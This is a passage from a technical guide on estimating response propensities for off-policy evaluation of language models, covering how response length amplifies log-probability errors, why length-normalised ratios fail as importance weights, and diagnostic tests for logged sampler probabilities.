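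A fine-tuned version of the old model falls in between. Li and colleagues found that the average software gap stayed about the same size while training changed the weights, but this does not show that individual responses kept the same errors. The company can estimate $\rho$ by scoring a sample of logged responses with both models on both the current server and the rescoring stack. Because the current server is only a stand-in for the old one, the estimate can help the company choose a numerator but cannot correct the propensities.

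## What response length does to propensities and their errors

Each token multiplies the propensity by at most 1, so long responses have very small propensities. At an average of −0.5 nats per token, the propensity is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ at 50 tokens and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ at 500. The decline is only roughly exponential, because some passages are more predictable than others. A 500-token passage copied from the prompt can therefore have a higher propensity than a 50-token poem.

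A tiny propensity is not a sign of error. If a model is equally likely to write any of a trillion responses, whichever one it writes has a propensity of one in a trillion. The importance weight depends only on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, so it can be moderate no matter how small both probabilities are.

A propensity cutoff that works for advertising can be wrong for text. It is reasonable to drop an advert with a propensity of 10⁻²⁰, because a target policy that showed it at all often would give it an enormous weight. For text at −0.5 nats per token, the same cutoff would remove every response longer than 92 tokens. A tiny propensity causes trouble if the target's probability is not tiny too. For example, a greedy target puts probability 1 on a single response. If that response has 500 tokens at −0.5 nats each under the logging policy, its weight is $e^{250}$, and every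 other response has weight zero.

### How token errors add up

Length also magnifies errors. Let $\delta_t$ be the true log-probability of token $t$ minus the recorded one, so that a positive value means the record is too low. The weight of an $n$-token response is then wrong by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, where

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t$$

If each error has mean $b$ and standard deviation $s$, and the errors are independent, $\Delta$ has mean $nb$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{n}$. The systematic part grows in proportion to length, while the random part grows with the square root of length because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

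Take $s = 0.02$ nats, which is similar to the gaps between 16-bit programs described earlier, and $b = 0.002$, which is what an analyst gets by ignoring a kept mass of 0.998:

| Tokens | Random part (one standard deviation) | As a factor | Systematic part | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 nats | 1.15 | 0.1 nats | 1.11 |
| 500 | 0.45 nats | 1.56 | 1 nat | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 nats | 4.1 | 10 nats | 22,000 |

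The two parts are equal at $(s/b)^2$ tokens, which is 100 here. Beyond that length, the bias is the larger part, even though it is a tenth of the random error at any single token. *A geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* (2026) gives a similar example where token ratios of 1.001 multiply to about 7.4 over 2,000 tokens.

Measurements from reinforcement learning support the square-root rule. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities a model gave 217,454 responses before and after updates to its weights. The standard deviation of the log-ratio for whole responses was about 0.0304 times the square root of the length, or 0.68 nats at 500 tokens and 2.1 at 5,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found the same growth within responses at three points in the training of a 4-billion-parameter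 model. Both studies measured real differences between two sets of weights, but numerical errors add up in the same way. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between two programs with identical weights also grew with response length.

For a 500-token response, keeping the systematic and random errors each below 0.1 nats, or about 10% of the weight, requires a bias under roughly 0.0002 nats per token and a standard deviation under roughly 0.0045. At 5,000 tokens, the limits fall to 0.00002 and 0.0014. The net gaps of 0.0004 to 0.0007 that Ke and colleagues measured between vLLM and Transformers exceed the bias limit even at 500 tokens. For long responses, recording the sampler log-probabilities may be the only way to stay within these limits.

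### Correlated errors

Token errors are probably not independent. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, errors two tokens apart 0.25, and so on, the variance of the sum triples, and the random part at 500 tokens rises from 0.45 to 0.77 nats. It still grows with the square root of length. Mao and colleagues rely on a version of the central limit theorem that permits this kind of short-range dependence.

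A weak correlation across the whole response does more damage. If every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = s^2\big[\,n + n(n-1)\rho\,\big]$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 1.1 nats at 500 tokens and 10 at 5,000. So a correlation too small to notice between any two tokens has about the same effect as the bias of 0.002.

Such errors can arise when something affects a whole response at once. For example, kept mass may be lower throughout a story than throughout a piece of code. If an analyst corrects only for the average kept mass, the estimated propensities will be too low for the stories and too high for the code.

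Even if these errors average to zero across the logged responses, the weights will be too high on average, because exponentiating makes the overestimates larger than the underestimates. If $\Delta$ is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.1, the average weight is too high by a factor of 1.8, and a small share of the responses accounts for most of that excess.

### How length-dependent errors bias a comparison

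The self-normalised estimator cancels a constant per-token error only if every response has the same length. In a real log, where lengths vary, the error shifts weight towards either long or short responses.

Suppose the target and logging policies are identical. They produce 50-token and 500-token responses equally often, and users approve of 40% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones. Every weight should be 1, and the true approval rate is 0.60. Now suppose the analyst uses sampler values in the numerator but raw values in the denominator, with a kept mass of 0.99 at each step. A short response gets a weight of $0.99^{-50}$, or 1.65, and a long one gets $0.99^{-500}$, or 152. The self-normalised estimate is

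$$\frac{1.65 \times 0.4 + 152 \times 0.8}{1.65 + 152} \approx 0.80$$

This is almost exactly the approval rate of the long responses, because they have 99% of the total weight. The opposite mistake, with raw values in the numerator and sampler values in the denominator, gives 0.40, the approval rate of the short responses, and both results are believable.

Much smaller errors also have an effect:

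| Error in the recorded propensities | Weight of a long response relative to a short one | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.60 |
| Random rescoring errors, $s = 0.02$ | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| Too low by 0.002 nats per token | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| Too high by 0.002 nats per token | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Raw values, kept mass 0.99 | 92 | 0.80 |

Random rescoring errors give long responses too much weight, for two reasons. They make the recorded propensities too low by about $s^2/2$ nats per token on average, as described earlier, and exponentiating the random part of the error raises the log of the average weight by about the same amount. For a response of $n$ tokens, the average weight is therefore too large by a factor of about $e^{ns^2}$.

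The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second candidate writes the same two lengths equally often, but users approve of 70% of its responses at either length. Its true rate is 0.70, ten percentage points higher than the old model's. If the analyst evaluates both with raw denominators, the old model gets 0.80 and the second candidate gets 0.70.

These effects of length don't matter to the self-normalised estimate if feedback is unrelated to length. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that length correlates with reward in the training of language models. This may not hold for user ratings, but a company can check by comparing approval rates for short and long responses in its own log.

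Length also matters when responses with extreme weights are discarded, because longer responses are more likely to have them. Mao and colleagues derive how often a log-ratio falls outside a fixed range, assuming that it is normally distributed around zero. With their measured spread and a range of 0.6 to 1.667 for the ratio, 2% of 50-token responses, 45% of 500-token responses and 81% of 5,000-token responses would fall outside it. In the example above, this rule would discard mostly long responses, and the plain average of the rest would be 0.54.

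In Mao and colleagues' training experiments with a fixed range, responses grew very long and filled up with padding. They suggest that the range excluded long wrong answers from the updates, so the model never learned to avoid them. Widening the range in proportion to the square root of length kept the exclusion rate nearly constant and gave better test scores on the larger of two models. A fixed but much wider range did not help. In evaluation, a range that grows with length would remove the preference for short responses, but it would still discard correct weights.

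### Why the average token log-probability is not a propensity

Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens gives the log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This mean doesn't shrink just because a response is longer, and it is useful for comparing how predictable two texts are, but it is not the probability of anything the sampler does. In the earlier example, the logging policy wrote "Yes." and its end token with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The geometric mean is 0.65, but the policy writes this response 27% of the time. Geometric means also don't sum to 1 over the possible responses. If a model could write a million responses with a geometric mean of 0.6 each, the means would sum to 600,000.

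Taking the ratio of two geometric means doesn't fix this. It gives

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/n}$$

which is the importance weight's $n$-th root, where $n$ is the response's length. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, use this quantity in GSPO, a reinforcement learning method from Alibaba's Qwen team.

In the first worked example, the logging policy mostly produces A, the target produces A and B equally often, and users much prefer B. The table shows the self-normalised estimate with the correct weights and with the length-th root:

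| Weight used | A's weight | B's weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratio | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Root, if A has 2 tokens and B has 4 | 0.791 | 1.257 | 0.47 |
| Root, if A has 200 tokens and B has 400 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.42 |

The old policy's approval rate is 0.42. At realistic lengths, the root makes every weight close to 1, so the estimate is the average rating in the log. An analyst would conclude that the new model is no better than the old one, regardless of how good the new model is.

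Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, derive the general result. For responses of a fixed length $n$, weighting by the root amounts to replacing the target with a distribution proportional to

$$\mu(y \mid x)^{1 - 1/n}\; \pi(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

At 500 tokens, the exponent on the target is only 0.002, so this distribution is almost the same as the logging policy. The root also gives equal weight to responses whose correct weights are very different. If the target's log-probability is higher than the logging policy's by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the root is 1.01 at any length, but the correct weight is 1.6 for a 50-token response and 148 for a 500-token one.

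An average can also make a large discrepancy look negligible. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, give the example of an 8,619-token response whose geometric mean token ratio differed from 1 by a factor of only 1.0025. Over the whole response, that adds up to 21.5 nats, a factor of about two billion. They are concerned about using averages to filter training data, because token ratios of 10 and 0.1 cancel and hide two large changes. In an importance weight, the same cancellation is correct, because the response is equally likely under both policies.

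### Why training uses the root anyway

Zheng and colleagues take the root because, without it, changes in a few tokens can make the ratio for a whole response fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

The reduction in variance is large. Zhang, Ye and colleagues show that if token ratios are independent and the ratio at step $t$ has variance $\chi_t^2$, the full ratio has variance

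$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 + \chi_t^2) - 1$$

If each token ratio has a variance of 0.01, meaning it typically differs from 1 by about 10%, the full ratio over 500 tokens has a mean of 1, a variance of 144 and a standard deviation of 12. Its 500th root has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. In a training batch of a few hundred responses, using the full ratio could let a handful of them determine the whole update.

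The resulting bias is less harmful in training than in evaluation. In training, the old and new policies are usually only a few updates apart, so treating them as nearly equal causes less error. The model then generates new responses for the next update, and developers can also test the trained model directly. In evaluation, an off-policy estimate may describe a model very different from the old one, and no later step in the calculation corrects the estimate.

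Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GSPO and got higher accuracy than with GRPO, the standard method based on token ratios, using the same amount of compute. They also no longer needed to replay expert routing. But the root may contribute little to these gains. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares a close variant of GSPO with a version that keeps the clipping but drops the importance weights. The two learning curves mostly overlap, which suggests that the benefit comes from excluding responses that have drifted too far. GSPO's results are therefore not evidence that the root can replace an importance weight.

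Even the clipping range depends on response length when expressed as a full ratio. Zheng and colleagues cap the root at 1.0004, which allows a full ratio of up to 1.2 for a 500-token response and 7.4 for a 5,000-token one.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" also suggests that GSPO could use the serving engine's log-probabilities without recomputing them, because sequence likelihoods tolerate differences in precision better than token likelihoods do. This is true of the average log-probability per token, because independent errors in the average shrink as the response gets longer. With $s = 0.02$ and 500 tokens, the random error is 0.0009 nats in the average but 0.45 nats in the sum, which the propensity requires.

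Some training methods reduce variance without taking a root. Zhang, Ye and colleagues weight each token's update by the product of the ratios up to that token, leaving out the later ones. With clipping limits that widen with position, this raised average accuracy on four maths competitions from GSPO's 47.7% to 51.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 55.5% to 58.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The later ratios can't be left out when users rate a complete response, because the rating can depend on every token.

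Per-token ratios also drop the earlier factors. Han and Hu explain that these ratios are more numerically stable than the product but lead to an unbiased estimate of a different quantity. The ratios correct the choice of each token, while the text before it still comes from the old policy. In training, this gives a surrogate objective that is reliable as long as the two policies are close. In evaluation, multiplying a user's rating by the ratio for one token estimates how users would rate a response in which the new model chose that token and the old model wrote everything else. Averaging over all 500 tokens of a response gives the effect of changing one token in 500, which is very weak evidence of how users would rate a response written entirely by the new model.

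## Testing propensities before using them

A wrong propensity usually looks as plausible as a right one, so an analyst should test the calculation before using it to judge a model. The four tests below are listed in the order to run them. The frequency test comes first because it compares propensities with what the service returns. The other three compare one set of calculated numbers with another, so they can miss a mistake that affects both.

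### Comparing propensities with frequencies

An analyst can test computed propensities by counting responses to a prompt with few possible answers, such as a request to name a colour in one word. The analyst sends the prompt 10,000 times and compares each answer's share of the results with its computed propensity. Counting cannot estimate the propensity of a long response.

Suppose there are five possible answers with the raw probabilities from the earlier example, 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and a top-p of 0.9 drops the last one. The likeliest answer then has a propensity of 0.526. Over 10,000 draws, the standard error of its share is

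$$\sqrt{\frac{0.526 \times 0.474}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005$$

An analyst who used the raw value of 0.50 would find that the observed share differs from it by about five standard errors. The mistake is even clearer with the fifth answer, which would be expected to appear 500 times from its raw probability but never appears. The test also shows whether the engine applies temperature before or after top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, the fourth answer never appears if temperature comes first, but appears about 650 times if top-p comes first.

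Only this test, of the four, covers everything between the model and the user, including retries, filters, best-of-n selection and routing. The requests therefore have to go through the same application as users' requests, at a normal load. The seed must be unset, since a fixed seed could return the same answer 10,000 times. If the old service no longer exists, the log may contain a substitute, such as thousands of conversations that open with "hi" under identical instructions.

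The test needs a prompt on which truncation removes at least a few percent of the probability. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the raw and sampler values agree, and the test passes whichever the code uses.

Small errors also go undetected. A bias of 0.002 nats per token changes the propensity of a two-token answer by 0.4%, and detecting that would take over half a million draws. Over 500 tokens, the same bias changes the propensity by a factor of 2.7.

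### The mean-ratio test

Let $q$ be the true sampler distribution at one step and $S$ its kept set. Let $g$ be any distribution that sums to 1 and gives no probability to tokens outside $S$. For a token drawn from $q$, the expected ratio is

$$\sum_{i \in S} q_i\, \frac{g_i}{q_i} = \sum_{i \in S} g_i = 1$$

Li (2025) uses this property to compare two programs that run the same model, in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (verl is a reinforcement learning library). To test a log, the analyst divides $g$ by the recorded probability of each drawn token and averages the results over the whole log. If the recorded values are correct, the average should be close to 1.

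A good choice for $g$ is the logging model's own distribution, rescored at the same temperature and rescaled over the logged kept set. Each ratio is then close to 1, so the average has little noise. If the log doesn't include the kept sets, the analyst can rebuild them with slightly stricter settings, such as top-k 15 for a log made with top-k 20, which keeps nearly all of $g$ inside the sampler's support.

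The test has much more power on single tokens than on whole responses. Given the text so far, each token's ratio has an expected value of 1, so deviations at different positions are uncorrelated and the standard error shrinks with the total number of tokens. Suppose $g$ comes from a somewhat different model, so that token ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the recorded log-probabilities are too low by 0.002 nats. The log has 1,000 responses of 500 tokens:

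| Ratio averaged over | Average | Standard error | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.002 | 0.00014 | 14 standard errors |
| Whole responses | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 standard errors |

A real sample of whole responses would often average well below 2.7, because much of that value comes from a few rare responses with huge ratios, which the sample may miss.

### When a mean of 1 proves nothing

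The mean-ratio test fails if the analyst compares raw values with raw values. With a kept mass of 0.95 and identical models, the averages are:

| Rescored value | Recorded value | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled over the kept set | Sampler | 1 |
| Rescaled over the kept set | Raw | 1.053 |
| Raw | Sampler | 0.95 |
| Raw | Raw | 1 |

In the last row, the recorded probabilities are too low by a factor of 0.95, which raises the ratio. The rescored distribution also puts 5% of its probability on tokens the sampler could not draw, which lowers the average by the same factor. The two errors cancel whatever the truncation settings were. Wang and colleagues point out that the values vLLM returns by default lead to this result.

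The same thing happens whenever both sides share a mistake, such as the same wrong temperature. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes a related case. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities itself, the KL divergence measures stayed nearly flat for 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. When the trainer used vLLM's recorded probabilities instead, the same measures rose noticeably.

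Analysts who use verl may already have the result of the mean-ratio test in their training logs. Let $\rho$ be the trainer's probability of a token divided by the server's. verl logs two estimates of the KL divergence, a direct estimate that averages $-\log \rho$ and one called K3 that averages $\rho - \log \rho - 1$. Subtracting the direct estimate from K3 gives exactly the mean ratio minus 1. If every ratio is 0.99 because the trainer ignores truncation, the direct estimate is 0.010 and K3 is only 0.00005.

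verl's chi-squared metric, the average of $\rho^2$ minus 1, shows the same fault. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) equates it with the variance of the token weights, because their mean is 1. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, describes it as always non-negative. But if every ratio is 0.99, the metric is −0.02. A clearly negative value therefore means that the trainer gives probability to tokens that the sampler dropped.

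Even a well-designed mean-ratio test can miss errors. The average barely changes if the recorded values come from a slightly different but properly normalised distribution. Random differences of 0.02 nats per token raise it by only about 0.0004. Errors can also cancel between groups, for example if the recorded values are too low for stories and too high for code. The analyst should therefore repeat the test for each type of request and each range of lengths.

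### Plotting the gap

The gap is a token's recorded log-probability minus its rescored one. If the recorded values are the sampler's, the gap should average slightly above zero over a large log. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured 0.0008 nats per token for an unmodified vLLM server in bfloat16, a useful baseline. Li notes that the measured value can be negative. This may be chance in a small batch, but a persistently negative average over a large log means the recorded values are not the sampler's.

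Plotting each response's total gap against its length separates three kinds of error. A steady per-token bias gives a sloping line, and at the baseline rate a 500-token response has a total gap of 0.4 nats. Random errors give a scatter that widens with the square root of length. A constant offset at every length suggests one mistake per response, such as a missing end token.

Plotting the gaps against token position shows where a mistake occurs. Large gaps in the first few tokens suggest the wrong prompt or chat template, and a large gap at the end suggests a problem with the end token or a stop string. A jump after a tool call suggests that the software rewrote the context.

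Plotting the gap between recorded and rescored log-probabilities (recorded minus rescored) against token probability can reveal a temperature error. In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, if the recorded values include the temperature of 0.5 and the rescored values do not, the gap is +0.31 for the most likely token and −3.2 for the least likely. If the rescored values instead leave out truncation, all the gaps are positive, apart from numerical noise.

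Numerical noise produces wider gaps in log-probability for uncertain tokens, as described earlier, but the gaps in log-odds should have roughly the same spread at every level of uncertainty. When Yu and colleagues plotted the log-odds gaps for a mixture-of-experts model, the spread changed by less than a factor of two over six orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

For tokens with probability close to 1, the gap may be only rounding error from how the software stored the numbers. Yu and colleagues' training runs stored log-probabilities at a resolution of about 0.005 nats. A correction acted on differences smaller than that, which were rounding error, and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%. Propensities therefore need 32-bit storage.

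The analyst can find the source of a numerical gap by changing one engine setting at a time. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide for its NeMo RL training library, includes a script that compares vLLM's compiled mode with its slower uncompiled one. In the example output, 96 of 515 prompt log-probabilities differed by more than the tolerance of about 0.001, and the largest difference was 0.39 nats. Turning off one compiler component removed the differences. A second script compares token-by-token generation with scoring in a single pass. The guide also recommends checks at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32.

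### Counting impossible tokens

When the analyst rebuilds the kept sets for a log, the last test is to measure the share of drawn tokens that fall outside them. A share far above the usual 0.06% means the assumed settings are too strict or in the wrong order. In the five-token example at a temperature of 0.7, the wrong order would exclude 6.5% of the drawn tokens.

The count of missing tokens cannot show that the assumed settings are looser than the server's. If the server used top-k 20 and the analyst assumes no truncation, every drawn token is in the assumed set, so the count is zero. The ranks of the drawn tokens can reveal this error. If none of 100,000 drawn tokens ranks below twentieth, the server almost certainly applied top-k 20, whatever the request specified.

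A similar check finds an undeclared top-p setting. For each drawn token, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the tokens ranked above it, after applying the temperature and any top-k. Under top-p 0.95, this total is always below 0.95, so a histogram of the totals stops abruptly there. If truncation at 0.95 would remove 1% of the probability on average, then without it about 100 of every 10,000 drawn tokens would have totals of 0.95 or more.

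### Thresholds in the documentation

NeMo RL, verl and ms-swift, another training framework, each document diagnostics for the difference between a serving engine and a trainer. The ideal values follow from the mathematics. Two identical distributions have a mean ratio of 1 and a KL divergence of 0. The documentation gives no derivation for any of the warning levels, so they are best read as conventions from training:

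| Software | Diagnostic, per token by default | Documented level |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo RL | Average of $\exp(\lvert\text{gap}\rvert)$ | Investigate above 1.05 |
| verl | Mean weight | Warn below 0.5 or above 2.0 |
| verl | Standard deviation of weights | Warn above 1.0 |
| verl | Effective sample size, as a share of the batch | Warn below 0.3 |
| verl | KL divergence | Warn beyond 0.1 in either direction |
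| verl | Chi-squared | Warn above 1.0 |
| verl, earlier version | Smallest token ratio | Reject the response below 0.0001 |
| ms-swift | Mean weight | Ideal value 1.0, no warning level |
| ms-swift | Cap on weights | 2 by default |

The earlier version, verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* (2025), also gives target values, such as an effective sample size above 0.5 and fewer than 5% of responses rejected.

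verl's levels do not form a consistent set. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread, and for weights with a mean of 1 it equals $1/(1+\chi^2)$. A standard deviation of 1.0 corresponds to a chi-squared of 1.0 and an effective sample size of 0.5, so two of the warnings appear together, long before the third at 0.3.

Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. verl's `chi2_seq` multiplies the token ratios of a response, while the version in Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* uses their geometric mean. For 500 independent token ratios, each with a variance of 0.01, verl's metric is about 144 and Swift's is about −0.01.

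All of these levels are too loose for propensities. NeMo RL's limit of 1.05 allows an average absolute gap of about 0.05 nats per token. Over a 500-token response, this puts the propensity off by a factor of about 4 if the gaps are random, and about 40 billion if they all have the same sign. Recording raw values when the kept mass is 0.99 gives a score of 1.01, which passes easily, but makes the propensity of a 500-token response wrong by a factor of 152. NVIDIA acknowledges that the test also does not cover tokens that the serving engine never draws. The guide recommends a second run with samples from the training program, but adds that in practice NVIDIA uses only the first run.

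A better limit is based on response length. For 500-token responses, the limit given earlier is a bias of 0.0002 nats per token, which is 500 times smaller than verl's warning level for KL divergence. If token ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean-ratio test can detect a bias of that size at three standard errors with about 90,000 tokens, or 180 responses. The test is this precise only if the kept sets were logged or rebuilt more strictly, because a few wrongly included tokens could shift the average by more than 0.0002.

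### A worked diagnosis: ServiceNow's move to a new engine

*vLLM V0 to V1* (May 2026) describes how ServiceNow moved its reinforcement learning system, PipelineRL, from vLLM 0.8.5 to 0.18.1. The case is useful because several faults were present at once. Early in training, the new version's reward, entropy, KL divergence and clip rate (how often the probability ratio hit the training method's limits) drifted away from those of the old version.

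The team sorted the possible causes into three groups. The log-probabilities might have a different meaning, the engine might process the same requests differently, or the training method might need a correction for differences that nobody could remove. At first the team suspected the third group, which turned out to be premature. Four changes to the engine brought the new version back in line:

| Change | What it did |
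|---|---|
| Return processed log-probabilities instead of raw ones | Removed a constant offset and centred the mean ratio very close to 1 |
| Turn off prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling | Removed two defaults that differed from the old set-up, including reuse of cached results from before a weight update |
| Load new weights the way the old engine did | Reduced how far the server's weights fell behind the trainer's |
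| Compute the final layer in 32 bits | Matched the precision that the trainer used for its logits |

Using processed values alone did not remove the mismatch. The mean ratio was already almost exactly 1, but clip rate, KL divergence, entropy and reward still differed from the old run. The mean-ratio test can miss problems such as old weights or a less precise final layer, because both still produce properly normalised distributions and so hardly affect the average. The team also tried batch-invariant kernels in a separate test, and the mismatch remained.

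ServiceNow repaired the engine before adding corrections such as truncated importance sampling. A correction could have compensated for the broken engine, and the team would not have known whether the log-probabilities were right or whether correct ones still needed adjusting. In evaluation, an analyst who caps large weights before testing the propensities may likewise get a believable estimate from raw log-probabilities and never find the mistake.

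The migration team wanted the new engine to behave like the old one, which is a narrower goal than an evaluation has. They deliberately made it keep cached results when weights changed, as the old engine did. Agreement with a trusted older system doesn't prove that either system's propensities are correct, so a company that changes engines should also rerun the frequency test.

### From symptom to repair

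| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies disagree with propensities, but the token tests pass | Retries, best-of-n, filters or routing; or the same mistake on both sides of the token tests | Log every attempt and adjust for selection; recheck the sampler settings |
| Mean ratio above 1 | Recorded values are raw | Record processed values; correct old records with the kept mass or its equivalent at other temperatures |
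| Mean ratio below 1 | The rescored distribution includes tokens that the sampler dropped | Rescale it over the kept set |
| Gap positive for likely tokens, negative for unlikely ones | Only the recorded values include a temperature below 1 | Apply the same temperature when rescoring |
| Large gaps in the first few tokens | Wrong prompt or chat template | Score with the logged prompt token IDs |
| Large gap at the last token | Wrong end token or stop string | Check the finish reason |
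| Gaps of several nats on most tokens | Scores read from the wrong row of logits | Shift the positions by one |
| Average gap of several tenths of a nat | Wrong weights or missing adapter | Load the version that served the request |
| Small average gap with scattered outliers | Numerical mismatch, often in a mixture-of-experts model | Use recorded sampler values |
| Far more than 0.06% of drawn tokens outside the rebuilt sets | Assumed truncation too strict or in the wrong order | Find the real settings from token ranks and totals |
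| Many log-weights of exactly 20 or −20 | Code copied from verl, which clamps them there | Remove the clamp |

### Records that fail

If the whole log fails a test, the analyst should correct the calculation, recompute every record and run all four tests again, since one fault can hide another. Individual records can also fail because they have a missing finish reason, a positive log-probability, or fewer log-probabilities than tokens. If the token IDs and the model's weights still exist, the analyst can rescore these records and mark them as less accurate.

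The right way to handle a record that cannot be repaired depends on why it failed. If the cause was in place before the model began to respond, the analyst can drop every record that shares it and limit the conclusion to the rest. NVIDIA describes a bug of this kind in vLLM 0.14.0. When a test script put a model's first output into its next prompt, 2,047 of the 2,048 log-probabilities in the second response came back as "not a number". Dropping only the failed records could bias the sample toward certain kinds of response. Dropping every turn after the first avoids that bias, but the estimate then applies only to first turns.

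If the failure depends on the response itself, as when a storage limit cuts off long records, dropping the affected records biases the log. The analyst should give these records zero weight but still count them in $n$, and report a range, as for missing support.

A large gap between the recorded and rescored values is not a good reason to discard a record, because the recorded value may be the correct one. Training software can discard responses this way because it soon generates new ones. An earlier version of verl rejected a whole response over one extreme token, and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* lists an optional error threshold for each sequence. In a fixed log, such a rule would mostly remove long responses. The analyst should choose the rules for failed records before looking at any ratings, and report how many records each rule affected.
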